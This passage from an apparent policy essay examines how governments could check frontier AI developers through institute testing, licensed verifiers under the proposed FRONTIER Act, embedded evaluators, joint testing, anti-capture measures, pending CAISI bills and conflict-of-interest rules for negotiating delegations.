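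In sixty days, the agency could make 300 attempts at the earlier example's pace of five a day, and its chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time would fall to about 0.2%. But if the government missed the deadline, even for lack of testers, the developer could release its model.

Duties to publish protect against a company or a president burying an unwelcome result. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, makes a comparison with car safety, where the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The comparison has limits, because a full account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. A law could still require an institute to publish which version it tested, for how long, how often the model succeeded and whether the company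 had fixed the problem.

#### Independent auditors

Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill would create a market for outside checks. Developers' duties would increase with their size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

- A large developer would need revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. It would have to undergo an annual audit of whether it followed its own published safety framework, and publish a redacted version of the audit report.
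- A very large developer would need revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. It would also have to retain a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted material at any time, to judge whether its precautions were adequate.
- A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or its release.

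Verifiers would give governments a source of evidence besides the developer and a small public institute. They would also share financial auditors' problem of being hired by the companies they judge. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need a verifier, and a firm with two such clients of equal size would lose half its income from this work if one left.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a verifier would need "institutional independence" from the client it assesses. This is narrower than independence from the industry, since a firm staffed by former Anthropic employees could assess OpenAI using methods that both companies helped to develop. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry as a whole.

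#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see versions of a model that no institute receives, watch the company run its own tests and read records of what its agents did during training. In the Medicare case, an evaluator with access to those records might have noticed the breach long before OpenAI's security team recorded it.

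She would also spend every day among the company's engineers, where Kwak would expect relationships to influence her most. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York similarly placed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review led by David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, found its supervisors too deferential. One person he interviewed thought new examiners started to defer within weeks.

Rotating evaluators between companies every year or so would limit such attachments, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. It also matters who pays the evaluators and whether they can go to a government without the company's consent. Both promises are voluntary, so either company could withdraw.

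#### Shared testing

In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In joint testing, each team can catch the other's mistakes, and a government finds it harder to suppress a result that an ally also has.

Joint testing helps less when the developer controls what both teams see. If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each institute's misses happen because the company gave both teams a version of the model that did not show the ability, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Sharing the work therefore makes most sense if one of the governments, such as an EU member working with the AI Office, can demand the version it wants.

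### Making officials hear other views

Officials cannot learn how much danger is too much just from having access to a model. The remedies Kwak proposes for cultural capture would mostly require officials to listen to people outside their usual circle and defend their conclusions with evidence.

An agency could appoint a dissenter to argue against the prevailing view. Kwak cites an experiment on legal disputes in which people on each side had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This removed their bias toward their own side and made settlement easier. In the hacking exercises case, a dissenter could have asked why the institute accepted one half as the threshold for serious risk, and the minister's page might then have mentioned one fifth. But the experiment's setting was very different from a foreign ministry, and colleagues soon learn to discount somebody whose job is to disagree.

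Hiring people from different backgrounds could have a similar effect without giving anyone that role. A Republican bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have the federal cybersecurity agency run a pilot programme to recruit specialists from national laboratories and universities as well as companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The programme would not help CAISI, and university researchers trained on the companies' models may still share the companies' assumptions.

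Kwak also raises the idea of a public advocate, an official who represents the public in an agency's proceedings. Another approach, tripartism, gives a non-governmental group the same access as the companies and the right to enforce the rules itself. Groups would compete for the position, which should make it harder for the industry to win one over. A summit has no rules for such a group to enforce, but a government could let the group see and comment on draft positions. The government would probably have to pay the group to take part.

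Outside review lets officials hear opinions they would otherwise miss, but they may reject those opinions. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. A Fed vice-chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy.

Whitehouse and Leach (2013), in *Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose that Congress look for capture across the whole government through regular hearings instead of inquiries after disasters. Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, has also pressed for an inspector general for regulatory capture. This official could compare how several agencies treat the same company, but would need protection from dismissal by the president, who removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

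The best evidence for any of these safeguards comes from public health agencies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argues that they have resisted regulatory capture better than most agencies, in large part because they built their own expertise. They had decades to do it, and their success may have other causes, but his argument fits what the people Wei and colleagues interviewed recommended for AI. The interviewees mainly wanted more technical expertise in government and civil society. They also suggested independent funding for AI research, stronger transparency and ethics requirements, more access for civil society and various procedural safeguards.

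### The bills on CAISI

Expertise inside the government is of little use if a president can dissolve or ignore the institute that holds it. No statute establishes CAISI or sets out its duties. Several bills would change that or add other checks.

| Bill | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Gives CAISI a legal basis and up to $20 million a year | Through the House Science Committee in June, with no floor vote by mid-September |
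| Great American AI Act (draft) | Gives CAISI $300 million over three years and moves it out of NIST | Split by its sponsors into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits and licensed verifiers | Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Makes NSA reviews compulsory | Before two House committees since November |

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June (U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). A week later, the text before the House Science Committee was its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The amendment's most useful provision for forming a national position would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June, the requirement might have put the director,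 Chris Fall, in the early discussions about Mythos, though nobody would have had to follow his advice.

The bill would do much less about dependence on companies. Testing would remain voluntary, and the director could publish an evaluation or keep it private. CAISI could not publish information a company had given it without that company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. Reiss would probably consider this a sensible bargain, since companies tell more to an agency that cannot use the information against them. But a treaty that obliged governments to act on their test results would need a different law.

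The bill would also leave the director exposed to political pressure, because the job would have no fixed term and the annual report to Congress would come from the Commerce Secretary. The centre would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no conflict-of-interest rules, so only the general federal rules would apply to CAISI's staff.

The bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at no more than the vice president's salary, which is under $300,000. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the 15-person cap and then withdrew it. The bill would also let CAISI share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, but not with one in China or another "foreign adversary". Bessent nevertheless expects the US and Chinese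 governments to exchange testing practices.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Transformer reports that the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it within the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce instead.

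Moving CAISI would change which other aims compete with testing. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the Departments of Energy, War and State, because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth. Energy has national security resources, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. At State, testers would be closest to the negotiators, who might press them for results that suit the talks. The House bill would only allow the Commerce Secretary to study a move within his own department, and would not require him to do so.

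The sponsors split the draft because up to eight committees would otherwise have had a claim on it, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In September, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a floor vote in December. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and that Trahan may pursue a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Bills not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

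### Independence from companies and from leaders

Some of these measures would reduce the companies' influence by giving more power to presidential appointees. The Commerce Secretary would issue the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, a military intelligence agency would run Gottheimer's reviews, and CAISI's testers already answer informally to the White House. A president friendly with one developer and hostile to another could use such powers to favour the first.

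The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection against this. The Secretary would have to put his finding in writing and justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, and a federal court could review it. This would be the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Under such a law, the people who competed over Mythos in June would have had to argue from evidence that a judge could read. The bill's only check on a Secretary who does nothing after a verifier warns him is a requirement for twice-yearly reports to Congress on how he has used the power.

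Fixed terms for directors, a duty to publish and reports straight to Congress would all make an institute harder to silence. They would also make a president less willing to include it in private discussions, and he could rely on friends from industry instead. UK AISI has gained influence by being close to the prime minister, who could take that influence away.

### Delegations and summit advisers

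Some conflict-of-interest rules still apply when officials negotiate internationally. US government employees on a delegation must stay out of particular matters that affect their shares, British officials must declare their interests, and European Commission staff remain bound by the EU's rules. These rules apply only to people who hold a government post.

Under 18 U.S.C. 207(b), a former American official who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation in her last year in government may not use its confidential information to advise anyone else on it for a year after leaving. "Treaty" here means an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. The declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris did not need it, and neither did the incident channel with China, so this provision would not have stopped an official who had worked on any of them from advising a developer on the next round. Other laws would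 still forbid her to reveal classified information.

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly do not constrain outside advisers. Members of the president's technology advisory council, where Sacks now sits, usually serve as special government employees, but much of what they discuss is too broad to count as a "particular matter" that would require recusal. A chief executive who travels with the president as a guest holds no government post, so he has nothing to recuse himself from and no cooling-off period to serve. Huang, for example, did not have to sell his Nvidia shares before flying to Beijing on Air Force One.

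A government could at least publish the names, employers and shareholdings of everyone who travelled with or formally advised its delegation. This would cost little and would not drive away recruits. It would not cover private phone calls, but it would show other governments whose advice might be behind the delegation's positions in negotiations.
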